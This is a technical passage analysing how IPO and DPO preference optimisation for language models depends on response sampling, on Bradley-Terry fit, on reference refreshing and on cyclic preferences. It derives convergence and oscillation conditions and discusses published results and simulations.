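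The IPO solution can depend on how responses are sampled. It is independent of sampling only if P_ij, the probability that response i beats response j, equals 1/2 + u_i − u_j for some fixed numbers u. This means that i's win rate against k, minus 1/2, must equal the sum of the same quantity for i against j and for j against k. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, log-odds add in this way, but win rates generally don't. When they don't, sampling changes the probabilities the IPO policy gives the responses, but not the order in which it ranks them.

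A consistent order of preference does not guarantee a Bradley-Terry fit. Wills and colleagues test the fit by adding the log-odds, log(P_ij/P_ji), around a triangle of responses. Under a Bradley-Terry model the total is zero because the score differences cancel, and if the total is zero for every triangle, suitable scores exist. In the example, the log-odds are 0.41 for response 1 over 2, 2.20 for 2 over 3, and −0.41 for 3 over 1, for a total of 2.20. The judge consistently ranks the responses 1, 2, 3, but a Bradley-Terry model that matched the first two comparisons would need response 1 to beat response 3 in 93% of comparisons instead of 60%. Wills and colleagues also show that a larger network can eliminate the error from limited capacity but not the error from this mismatch.

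If no Bradley-Terry model fits, DPO finds a compromise that depends on the mix of pairs in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fitted model minimizes the average KL divergence between true and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The compromises in the example are as follows.

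| Comparison | True probability | DPO fit, uniform sampling | DPO fit, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 1 beats 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 2 beats 3 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

Uniform sampling spreads the error evenly, at about 14 percentage points per pair. Under the skewed distribution, only about 6% of comparisons between different responses are between responses 2 and 3, so the fit can be wrong by 32 points on that pair while adding little to the loss. More comparisons would make these fitted values more precise but no closer to the true ones, because the mix of pairs would stay the same.

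### How often the Bradley-Terry model fits

Most preference datasets cannot settle this directly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that they typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, which is not enough to estimate a probability. In its experiments, the Bradley-Terry assumption did not hold, and the Bradley-Terry model predicted labelers' direct ratings poorly.

Disagreement among annotators is one likely reason the result depends on which responses are sampled. Even if each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices of people with different tastes generally don't. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two groups of equal size, where one group scores the responses 6, 1 and 4 and the other 3, 9 and 4. If responses 1 and 2 appear equally often, raising response 3's share of the samples from 2% to 4% switches DPO's top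 choice from response 2 to response 1. This small change is enough because responses 1 and 2 are almost tied, with response 2 winning 50.2% of their comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues found a similar switch with real opinions in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. They estimated scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then calculated each answer's average win rate. Moving 20% of the sampling probability away from a uniform distribution changed the top-ranked answer. They chose this question as an illustration, so the result shows that the problem can occur with real preferences but not how common it is.

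### Dependence that remains under Bradley-Terry preferences

The invariance theorem assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the K responses. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so training may be unable to change some probabilities without changing others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO's result can then depend on how the responses are sampled, even with infinite data and exact Bradley-Terry preferences.

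Their example has three responses with scores 2, 3 and 1. A single parameter t makes the policy proportional to (e^t, e^−t, 1), so raising the probability of response 1 always lowers that of response 2, the best one. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO increases t to match response 1's advantage. At β = 0.1, this reduces the policy's expected score from 2 to about 1.97. If nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, DPO decreases t instead, and the expected score rises to about 2.02. A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and the effect could be much smaller in a model with billions of parameters.

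The theorem also assumes that P is fixed, but some ways of building a dataset change P along with the responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fits whenever the preferred response comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The score of a response y is then log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly describes the DPO solution as a shift toward responses that are more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. The Olmo 3 pairs are close to this case because a different model writes each side. The scores in such data reflect the difference between the two models, so replacing either model changes P. If the current policy wrote all the rejected responses, the target would change every round, even though a Bradley-Terry model would fit each batch perfectly.

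### Which ranking guarantees survive

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every rival more than half the time. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every preference matrix. Suppose there are three responses, where response 1 beats both rivals with probability 1/2 + a and response 2 always beats response 3. IPO ranks responses by their average win rate against responses sampled from μ. The average for response 1 minus that for response 2 is a − μ_3/2, where μ_3 is the probability of sampling response 3. For any μ with μ_3 > 0, a positive margin a < μ_3/2 therefore puts response 2 first. DPO fails on the same examples because it ranks responses by the same averages.

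IPO with a fixed μ also does not always rank every response in the Smith set above every response outside it. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside the group. When preferences are transitive, the responses can be ordered so that each wins at least half its comparisons with any later one, but IPO does not always preserve that order.

The guarantee for the Condorcet winner holds again if developers can choose μ based on P. If nearly every sample is the Condorcet winner, each response's average win rate is close to its win rate against that winner, which is 1/2 for the winner itself and less for every other response. For the Smith set, developers can choose a μ that samples almost entirely from the set, in proportions that let every member win at least half the time against the mixture. Outsiders win less than half the time because they lose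 to every member.

These constructions require knowing which responses are best, which training is supposed to find out. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating P from earlier comparisons. Less extreme sampling may also be enough. In the worked example, response 3 only has to make up less than a quarter of the samples, and a policy that rarely writes poor responses might meet that condition without special design.

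For some transitive preferences, no choice of μ preserves the full order. Consider

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.6&0.75&0.55\\0.4&0.5&0.9&0.7\\0.25&0.1&0.5&0.6\\0.45&0.3&0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each response beats all those numbered after it. Response 1 ranks above response 2 only if responses 1 and 2 together appear more than 1.5 times as often as responses 3 and 4. Response 3 ranks above response 4 only if responses 3 and 4 together appear more than twice as often as responses 1 and 2. No distribution can satisfy both requirements.

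### Why strongly transitive preferences keep their order

Strong transitivity rules out these reversals. With the responses numbered from best to worst, a transitive preference matrix is strongly transitive if

$$P_{ik}\ge\max(P_{ij},\,P_{jk})\quad\text{for all } i<j<k$$

The condition is that the better response's probability of winning does not fall as the two responses get further apart in the order. A better response therefore does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, including the two responses themselves. Averaging over opponents preserves this advantage whatever their weights, so IPO keeps the order under any sampling distribution, and so does DPO. The three-response example violates the condition because response 1 beats response 3 in only 60% of comparisons, while response 2 beats response 3 in 90%.

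Every Bradley-Terry model is strongly transitive, but many strongly transitive matrices fit no Bradley-Terry model. For those matrices, the choice of which responses to sample cannot reverse the ranking under DPO but can still change the probabilities.

Chen and colleagues looked for strong transitivity in HelpSteer, NVIDIA's dataset of human ratings. They compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. Of 7,497 sets of four responses, about two-thirds (4,924) were strongly transitive. That share partly reflects the random choice of attributes, so it only roughly indicates how people compare whole responses.

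### How skewed sampling widens the gaps

Even when the order is safe, sampling more of the good responses can make the policy more concentrated. Under IPO, the gap between two responses is

$$\theta_i-\theta_j=\sum_k \mu_k\,(P_{ik}-P_{jk})$$

so each opponent k contributes the difference between the two responses' win rates against it. Good responses all beat a very poor one, which therefore does little to tell them apart. A strong opponent separates them more.

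In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 94% of the time. The win rates of A and B differ by 30 points against A (50% and 20%) but by only 14 against C (94% and 80%). With β = 5 and a uniform reference, uniform sampling gives IPO probabilities of 0.73, 0.21 and 0.06 for A, B and C. Sampling them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead gives 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08. The odds of A over B rise from 3.4 to 4.1, while the odds of B over C fall from 3.4 to 2.4, because B and C both lose to A so often that their win rates against it are close.

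Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the gap to widen. Suppose preferences are strongly transitive and the new sampling distribution raises the probability of the best response most, with progressively smaller increases or larger decreases further down the order. The gap between i and j then grows if, for every m, the average of P_ik − P_jk over the top m opponents is at least its average over all K, with strict inequality for some m. The pair A and B satisfies this condition, but B and C does not.

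The condition is easy to satisfy when a few responses are good and many are much worse. Chen and colleagues show that under a Bradley-Terry model, it holds for every pair of good responses if their scores are far enough apart. With 10 good responses among 10,000 and every other response scoring at least 7 points lower, a gap of about 0.016 is enough, which means the better response wins just 50.4% of comparisons. In iterated training, a round that favors the best responses also skews the sampling for the next round.

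For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result about small changes in sampling. When the gaps between responses are large, a slight shift toward uniform sampling, or toward the response that the policy ranks lowest, reduces a weighted total of those gaps, though any particular gap may not shrink. They state the result for any preference matrix, but it cannot hold for Bradley-Terry preferences, because the DPO solution then does not depend on the sampling distribution.

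## Sampling from the current model and refreshing the reference: conditions for convergence

When one round of training makes a response more probable, the next batch contains more of it, and a refreshed reference already favors it. To follow these effects over many rounds, Chen and colleagues put the on-policy share λ and the reference-refresh weight α into the exact solution for one round of IPO. The result is an iterated map, a rule that turns each policy into the next:

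$$\pi_{t+1}\propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\exp(\beta P\mu_t),\qquad \mu_t=\lambda\,\pi_t+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

The judge is fixed, and the idealizations of the one-round analysis hold in every round.

### Familiar recipes as corners of the map

| | λ = 0: a fixed source writes the responses | λ = 1: the current model writes them |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0: fixed reference | Offline training, where every round returns the same policy | Online IPO, and on-policy DPO with a fixed reference |
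| α = 1: latest model as reference | The same comparisons reused with a new reference each round | The common form of iterated DPO |

Many training methods fall between these extremes. Chen and colleagues attribute mixed sampling to IPO-MD, a variant of online IPO, and gradual reference updates to Trust-Region DPO.

The choice of λ can change which response ranks first. In the three-response example from the previous section, response 1 beats both rivals 60% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 90% of the time. With β = 5, a fixed uniform reference, a uniform starting policy and λ = 0, response 2 stays first in every round, with a probability of 47%. With λ = 1, the first round gives the same result, but the model now writes response 3 less than a quarter of the time, so the second round puts response 1 first. The probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 then settle at about 48%, 38%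 and 14%, so in this example training on the model's own samples converges and also corrects the ranking.

### Why a moving reference needs its own proof

When α = 0, the loop is ordinary repeated retraining. The convergence theorem for repeated retraining, which Farina and Perdomo restate in their work on minimal deployments, assumes that the loss ℓ(z; θ) is the same in every round.

When α is above 0, the reference in the loss also changes. Treating the reference's log-probabilities as data keeps the loss function formally fixed, but the theorem's constants then have to cover data that change directly with the model. The general theorem would also give a poor constant for IPO, because the curvature term γ is small when some response rarely appears in the data and few comparisons determine its probability. Using the exact IPO solution to prove directly that the map is a contraction avoids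 both problems.

### The condition for IPO

Let A be the matrix P − ½, with ½ subtracted from every entry, and let ‖A‖ be its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Chen and colleagues prove that the policies converge to a single limit from any starting policy if

$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\|A\|<1$$

The proof compares two copies of the loop that start from different policies.

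1. Describe each policy by its centered logits x, which are the log-probabilities of the responses minus their average. The softmax function, which exponentiates the entries and rescales them to sum to 1, turns x back into π.
2. In these coordinates, the map multiplies x by α, adds βλAπ after centering, and adds a vector b. The vector b contains the contributions of the fixed reference and the fixed source, so it is the same in every round. Using A instead of P only shifts every entry by the same amount, which centering removes.
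3. Apply the map to two policies with logits x and x'. The vector b cancels, and centering never lengthens a vector, so the new distance is at most α‖x − x'‖ + βλ‖A‖·‖π − π'‖.
4. Softmax at least halves distances, so ‖π − π'‖ ≤ ½‖x − x'‖.
5. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most α + (βλ/2)‖A‖. If this factor is below 1, the map is a contraction, and Banach's theorem gives a unique limit.

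Step 4 holds because softmax stretches a change in the logits by a factor of at most ½. That factor is at most the largest variance v_i can have over all unit vectors v, where i is a response drawn from π. The entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a quantity with range w has variance at most w²/4, which gives the ½.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that this factor cannot be improved. Softmax comes close to it when two responses share almost all the probability. Nair also notes that many earlier analyses used a factor of 1, which here would halve the range of β that the condition allows. The paper also studies two players in a zero-sum game who repeatedly respond to each other with softmax strategies. It shows that, with full updates, the players converge if the penalty weight exceeds half the norm of the payoff matrix. Since β is 1 divided by the penalty weight,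 this is the IPO condition at α = 0 and λ = 1.

If P is unknown, an upper bound on ‖A‖ can replace ‖A‖ in the condition. Every entry of A lies between −½ and ½, so ‖A‖ is at most (K − 1)/2, and the condition becomes α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. If the judge has a preference between each response and at most d others, d replaces K − 1.

### What the norm measures

‖A‖ can be positive even when a cycle is impossible, because A is zero only if the judge is indifferent between every pair of responses. With two responses, for example, a judge who prefers one of them 80% of the time gives ‖A‖ = 0.3. Chen and colleagues nevertheless interpret ‖A‖ as the strength of the part of P that can cause cycling. Their interpretation relies on a line in the proof stating that the rows of A sum to zero. That is true of a symmetric rock-paper-scissors cycle, but in the two-response example the rows sum to 0.3 and −0.3.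 The theorem still holds because the rest of the proof never uses that line.

The two-response case also shows that the condition is not necessary. The first response's average win rate exceeds the second's by 0.3 whatever the model samples, so each round multiplies the log-odds by α and adds a constant. The loop therefore converges for every β as long as α is below 1, and it converges in one round when α = 0. Yet the condition fails with β = 10 and λ = 1, because its left side is at least 1.5.

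Another weakness is that the norm grows with the number of responses. Suppose each response is replaced by 100 equally likely rewordings that the judge treats alike. Each group's total probability evolves exactly as the original response's probability did, but ‖A‖ becomes 100 times larger and the allowed β becomes 100 times smaller.

A sharper condition, which Chen and colleagues do not give, avoids both problems. It uses the fact that sampling affects the gap between responses i and j only if i's advantage over j, P_ik − P_jk, differs from one opponent k to another. Let R be the largest amount by which any such advantage varies across opponents. The loop converges if

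$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda R}{4}<1$$

To prove this, we measure the distance between two policies by s, the largest entry of x − x' minus the smallest. Under softmax, changing x' to x moves at most s/4 of the total probability between responses, because the amount moved is at most half the average absolute deviation of a quantity with range s, and that deviation is at most s/2. This moves at most λs/4 of the sampling probability, which changes any gap in average win rates by at most λRs/4. The distance at the next iteration is therefore at most (α + βλR/4)s.

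The table compares the largest β that each condition allows at α = 0 and λ = 1.

| Preferences | Limit from ‖A‖ | Limit from R |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, 80% | 6.7 | None |
| Bradley-Terry: A beats B 80%, B beats C 80%, A beats C 94% | 3.3 | 25 |
| 1 beats 2 and 3 60%, 2 beats 3 90% | 4.7 | 10 |
| Cycle: 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each 60% | 11.5 | 13.3 |

The earlier run with β = 5 violates the first limit in the third row but satisfies the second. For the cycle, the two limits are close because cycling accounts for all of A. Both limits are still conservative in this case, since the uniform policy becomes unstable only above β ≈ 17.

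R is at most 2, so α + βλ/2 < 1 guarantees convergence for any fixed judge and any number of responses. At β = 10, α = 0 and λ = 1, this condition fails, and proving convergence requires either R below 0.4 or a different argument. The value of R for a real judge over all the responses a language model might write is an empirical question.

### The condition for DPO

In the DPO version of the map, the scores θ that solve the DPO first-order condition replace Pμ. Chen and colleagues prove convergence if

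$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda}{m^2\,\sigma'(B)}<1,\qquad m=(1-\lambda)\min_i \pi_{0,i}$$

Here m is the lowest probability that any response can have of appearing in the data. B is the largest gap between two scores in θ under any sampling distribution the loop can produce, and the theorem assumes that B is finite. The slope σ'(B) is the rate at which a fitted win probability changes with the score gap when that gap is B.

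Since θ has no general formula, the proof follows that of the original performative-prediction theorem and divides the change in the loss's gradient by the loss's curvature. The curvature is at least K·m²·σ'(B). This bound includes m² because comparing two rare responses requires sampling both, and σ'(B) because the DPO loss flattens at large margins. The value of σ'(B) is at most 1/4, and it is about 0.01 if B corresponds to a 99% win probability. The gradient changes by at most 2K times the change in the sampling distribution, and softmax contributes a factor of ½. Dividing by the curvature bound gives the constant above.

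The DPO condition is very demanding. With three responses, a uniform fixed source, α = 0 and λ = ½, the rarest response has a guaranteed share of 1/6, so β must be below 1/72, or about 0.014, even with the most favorable B. In the same setting, the norm condition for IPO allows β up to 9.4 for the third matrix in the table. At λ = 1, m is zero and the DPO condition cannot apply. A language model also cannot satisfy it with any useful β, because a single long response has a tiny probability. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

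The actual difference between the two methods is much smaller. When all win probabilities are near one half, sampling changes the DPO scores about four times as much as the IPO scores. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, sampling does not change the DPO scores, so the distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of exactly α per round for every β and λ.

The dependence on the rarest response comes from the method of proof. Let E be the largest difference between a true win probability and the one DPO fits, over all the sampling distributions the loop can produce. Convergence then also follows from

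$$\alpha+\frac{\beta\lambda E}{\sigma'(B)}<1$$

This follows from differentiating the first-order condition as μ changes and comparing the response whose score rises fastest with the one whose score rises slowest. The average slope of σ at each is at least σ'(B), however rare the other responses are. The right-hand sides of the two equations differ by at most 2E times the total absolute change in μ, which is at most λs/2. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, E is zero and the condition reduces to α < 1. The limit on score gaps remains, so the bound is still weak for a judge with near-certain preferences.

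This is compatible with the fast convergence that Kim and colleagues prove for on-policy DPO (α = 0, λ = 1). Under their Bradley-Terry assumption, only sampling error has to shrink from round to round. Larger batches make it shrink faster and to a lower final level. The same two difficulties raise the minimum batch size in their theorem. It grows exponentially with the largest allowed reward gap, because of the flat part of σ, and it also grows when the ideal policy's responses vary little in some direction that the model needs to learn. They remove the exponential term from their main comparison by assuming bounded rewards.

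### What stability costs

The conditions suggest lowering β, λ or α, and each has a price.

With a fixed reference, a smaller β leaves the final policy closer to the reference, and running more rounds does not change this. In the two-response example with a uniform reference, IPO ends with 95% of the probability on the preferred response when β = 10 and 57% when β = 1. If the reference follows the model completely, lowering β only reduces how far the policy moves each round.

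**Lowering λ** draws more responses from a fixed source, which leaves fewer comparisons among the current model's responses. By Kim and colleagues' coverage argument, this slows learning most when the source rarely produces what the ideal policy would write. For IPO, a lower λ can also change where training converges, as it did when response 2 stayed first.

A well-chosen fixed source of samples can avoid the loss of speed. Kim and colleagues draw half the samples from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to be informative about every feature of the responses. DPO then reaches the desired accuracy in two rounds, with a batch size that does not depend on the starting model's coverage. Computing this distribution exactly requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is impractical for open-ended text.

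*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also finds an advantage for mixtures, in an analysis of individual gradient steps under Bradley-Terry preferences. With exact gradients, uniform sampling reduces the error by a constant factor per step, while the paper's mixed samplers roughly square it, so that 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers reduce the error by a constant factor per step until it reaches the noise level. These results support mixing to speed up learning, but they don't show whether it stabilizes training, because exact DPO would have no sampling feedback in this setting.

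**Lowering α** anchors the reference and limits how much the effects of successive rounds can add up. If a reward model supplies fixed scores and the reference is always the last policy, Kim and colleagues show that T exact rounds have the same effect as one round with β multiplied by T. They therefore recommend a fixed reference for on-policy DPO. For developers who want to keep the latest model as the reference, they offer a correction that subtracts part of the reward the policy has already absorbed. For exact updates, this correction is equivalent to lowering α. Subtracting half of the absorbed reward gives α = ½, and subtracting all of it gives a fixed reference.

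When the push is the same in every round, the policy eventually moves away from the reference by β/(1 − α) times that push. In the two-response example, α = 0.9 with β = 1 leads to the same policy as α = 0 with β = 10, but takes 44 rounds to cover 99% of the distance. Both IPO conditions depend on the same ratio, and the sharper one can be written as βλR/(4(1 − α)) < 1. Lowering α while raising β to keep the ratio constant therefore makes neither condition easier to satisfy. The loop may still behave differently at two settings with the same ratio, because small steps can damp overshooting, and a bound based only on distances does not account for this.

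A fixed reference can also stop training too early. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models that read both images and text, argues that this can happen when the original reference gives the preferred response very low probability. As the policy learns such a response, the margin relative to the reference grows very large, and the DPO gradient fades. At β = 10, the weight on a pair falls below 1% once the margin passes 46. If the losing response is 10²⁰ times as probable as the winner under the reference, the policy reaches that margin when it gives the two equal probability, before it has learned to prefer the winner. Ratios of that size are possible for long responses. Refreshing the reference resets the margin, but as Fu and Xue point out, it also carries any errors from the last round into the next objective.

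At α = 1, no choice of β or λ satisfies the conditions, but the average of the policies can still be useful. With λ = 1 as well, each IPO round multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of β times its win rate against the current policy. This is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, a standard no-regret method. From a uniform start, no response beats the uniform mixture of T successive policies with a probability above

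$$\frac12+\frac{\log K}{\beta T}+\frac{\beta}{8}$$

For 100 responses, β = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 56%. At β = 10 it exceeds 100% and gives no information. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), iterative Nash preference optimization returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds. A developer would have to store every policy to use this mixture unchanged.

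## Cyclic preferences and oscillation

In a Condorcet cycle, response 1 usually beats response 2, response 2 usually beats response 3, and response 3 usually beats response 1. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Each response then beats the next one in the cycle in two-thirds of comparisons. Whichever response the model favors, most annotators prefer another, so a model that trains on its own samples can keep shifting toward the response that beats its current favorite.

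Chen and colleagues analyze the symmetric case, where every response beats the next by the same margin a, between 0 and ½:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12+a&\tfrac12-a\\[2pt]\tfrac12-a&\tfrac12&\tfrac12+a\\[2pt]\tfrac12+a&\tfrac12-a&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The reference policy and the fixed source of samples are both uniform. The uniform policy is then stable, because every response wins exactly half its comparisons against it, so training favors none of them. Whether the loop reaches that policy depends on whether small departures from it shrink.

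### When small departures grow

Suppose the policy is uniform plus a small departure δ, whose three entries sum to zero.

1. Each probability is close to 1/3, so the log-probabilities differ from their uniform values by about 3δ. A refreshed reference keeps a fraction α of this, which contributes 3αδ to the new logits.
2. The sampling distribution shifts by λδ. This changes the average win rates by λAδ, where A is P − ½ as before, and the IPO update adds β times that change to the logits.
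3. Near the uniform policy, softmax turns a change in the logits into a third of that change in the probabilities. The next departure is therefore αδ + (βλ/3)Aδ.
4. On vectors that sum to zero, A² equals −3a² times the identity. So A turns a departure by a quarter of a circle and multiplies its length by √3·a.

The eigenvalues of the linearized IPO map are therefore

$$\alpha\pm i\,\frac{\beta\lambda a}{\sqrt3}$$

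The real part carries the old departure forward, and the imaginary part pushes it sideways. Since the two are at right angles, each round multiplies the length of the departure by the square root of α² + β²λ²a²/3. The uniform policy is unstable if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{\beta^2\lambda^2a^2}{3}>1$$

For DPO, the imaginary part is four times as large, because sampling moves DPO scores about four times as much when win probabilities are near one half. The instability condition becomes

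$$\alpha^2+\frac{16\,\beta^2\lambda^2a^2}{3}>1$$

If α = 1, meaning the loop always uses the latest model as its reference, both conditions hold for every positive β, λ and a. The loop then cannot settle on the uniform policy, however small the update in each round.

The table applies these formulas to a = 0.3, where each response beats the next in 80% of comparisons, with all samples coming from the current model. The second column uses the norm condition from the previous section.

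| Reference-refresh weight α | IPO provably converges for β below | IPO unstable for β above | DPO unstable for β above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 | 0.63 |
| 1 | No positive β | 0 | 0 |

The sharper condition based on R raises the limits in the second column to 4.44 and 0.44. A common setting for DPO, β = 10, is far above both thresholds for this cycle. At that β, with a fixed reference and λ = 1, the win rate around the cycle must reach about 67% for IPO to become unstable, but only 54% for DPO. This gap is partly due to scale, since near the uniform policy a DPO round at β acts like an IPO round at 4β.

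Here is what exact IPO does at β = 10 with a fixed reference, starting close to the uniform policy.

| Round | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

From round 4 on, each model mostly produces the response that beats the one its predecessor produced most often. The round-7 model wins 69% of comparisons with the round-6 model but only 48% with the round-4 model, so a win over the previous model doesn't establish overall progress. Each of these models wins exactly half of its comparisons with a uniform baseline.

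### What the linearization leaves open

The eigenvalues only describe how policies close to uniform behave. For β between 4.44 and 5.77 with a fixed reference, a policy that starts near uniform will return to it, but one that starts far away might not. The eigenvalues also don't give the size of the oscillations once the uniform policy is unstable.

One gap is easy to close. For any judge and any α below 1, the IPO loop has exactly one stable policy. If there were two, π and π' with logits x and x', subtracting their fixed-point equations and taking the dot product with π − π' would give

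$$(1-\alpha)\,(x-x')\cdot(\pi-\pi')=\beta\lambda\,(\pi-\pi')^{\top}A\,(\pi-\pi')=0$$

The right side is zero because A_ij = −A_ji. But softmax raises the probabilities of responses whose logits rise relative to the others, so the left side is positive unless the two policies are the same. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one stable policy exists.

In the symmetric cycle, the uniform policy is therefore the only possible limit. When the instability condition holds, small departures from it grow. Training also cannot reach it exactly from another policy, because two different policies never lead to the same next policy. Under this condition, training therefore never converges unless it starts at the uniform policy.

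At α = 1, the policy moves outward in every round. The KL divergence from the uniform policy to the current one rises by

$$\log\sum_i \pi_i\exp\big(\beta\lambda(A\pi)_i\big)$$

By Jensen's inequality, this is positive unless the policy is uniform. The policy spirals toward the edge of the simplex, and the probability of the currently least likely response approaches zero. The spiral can be slow at first. With a = 0.3 and β = λ = 1, a small departure from the uniform policy grows by about 1.5% per round.

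The symmetric cycle also leaves out the other responses a model could write. Suppose three responses form a cycle of margin a, split a total probability q equally at the stable policy, and each do equally well when the judge compares them with any other response. The same calculation then gives α ± iβλaq/√3 for shifts of probability among the three. If they share 10% of the probability, the β needed for instability is ten times as large as in the symmetric cycle, so cycles among responses the model rarely writes matter little.

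### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested whether less symmetric preferences also produce oscillation by running the loop on the HelpSteer matrices described earlier, which compare each pair of responses on a randomly chosen attribute. Because one pair might be compared on correctness and the next on verbosity, the preferences can form a cycle even though the ratings on any single attribute never do.

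Of the 7,497 matrices, 118 (1.6%) were cyclic. Chen and colleagues ran these and the 4,924 strongly transitive ones for 3,000 rounds from a uniform start, and excluded the rest. The policy was a list of four probabilities rather than a trained language model, and they computed it exactly in each round.

In their cyclic matrix example, each of three responses beats the next in a cycle with probability 73%, and a fourth beats none of them. The policy settled at the baseline setting and oscillated when they raised either α to 0.9 or the product βλ to 8. The text gives βλ = 0.4 for the run with α = 0.9, but this is probably a misprint for 4.0, because the condition based on R guarantees convergence at 0.4.

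Across all 118 cyclic matrices, they measured how much each probability varied over time after an initial period. For IPO, the average variation rose with α and βλ, but it differed widely between matrices, and for some the probabilities may not have oscillated at all. For DPO, variation rose with β and λ but hardly changed with α. One explanation is that DPO's stronger response to sampling already dominates at the settings they tried.

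Chen and colleagues also replaced the exact win probabilities with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. The loop still oscillated, but runs with different estimates drifted out of phase, so averaging them made the oscillations look smaller. The same could happen in a benchmark that averages over many prompts, since each prompt has its own preference matrix and their oscillations may be out of phase.

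These simulations show that oscillation doesn't require a perfectly symmetric cycle. They provide little evidence of how often cycles occur, because the random choice of attributes created the cycles. That choice also stays fixed for each pair throughout a run. If annotators used different attributes on different occasions, the win probabilities would average over attributes, which might remove many of the cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a similar construction on another dataset, UltraFeedback, switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness to build four cyclic datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. These datasets are used to test preference models that can represent cycles.

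### The stable policy as a Nash equilibrium

The stable policy corresponds to a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy. Player one's payoff is the probability that its response beats the opponent's, minus its own KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, plus the opponent's KL penalty. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy.

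The IPO solution for samples from μ is the best reply to an opponent who plays μ. At α = 0 and λ = 1, a stable policy is a best reply to itself, so it is the Nash equilibrium of this KL-regularized game. Calandriello and colleagues prove this for online IPO and show that its expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, where a policy is trained against a frozen copy of itself. When the reference partly follows the model, the loop has the same equilibrium as a fixed-reference game with β/(1 − α) in place of β.

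The table shows oscillation because each exact round finds the best reply to the last model, and that reply then becomes the next opponent. A policy that mostly plays rock produces one that mostly plays paper, which the next round must then beat. The policy and its opponent change together, so the loop overshoots the equilibrium. Online IPO is less prone to this because it takes small gradient steps instead of solving each round exactly.

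Online DPO's stable policy generally differs from the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses, the policies coincide only if the judge is indifferent between the responses. The symmetric cycle is an exception because both methods leave the uniform policy unchanged.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarize articles. With the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO and 62% with a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, a game-theoretic method. They interpret this as evidence that online IPO came closer to a Nash optimum. But beating a few other policies does not show that no policy would beat it. They also compared only the best checkpoint from each method, so the results don't show whether any policy oscillated.

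### Ways to reach the equilibrium

**Averaging the policies.** In the example, averaging the policies from rounds 5 to 7 gives the three responses probabilities of 33%, 34% and 33%. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* approximates the Nash policy by applying no-regret learning to self-play between language models. The guarantees of no-regret learning hold for such averages. Developers must again store the old models, because averaging their weights does not generally give the same distribution as averaging their policies.

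**Taking smaller steps.** As noted earlier, the settings α = 0, β = 10 and α = 0.9, β = 1 have the same stable policy. With a = 0.3 and λ = 1, an IPO round multiplies a small departure from that policy by 1.73 at the first setting and by 0.92 at the second. Increasing α encourages oscillation if β stays the same, as Chen and colleagues conclude, but discourages it if developers reduce β to keep β/(1 − α) constant. With that ratio held at 10, IPO becomes locally stable once α exceeds 0.5, and DPO once α exceeds about 0.96.

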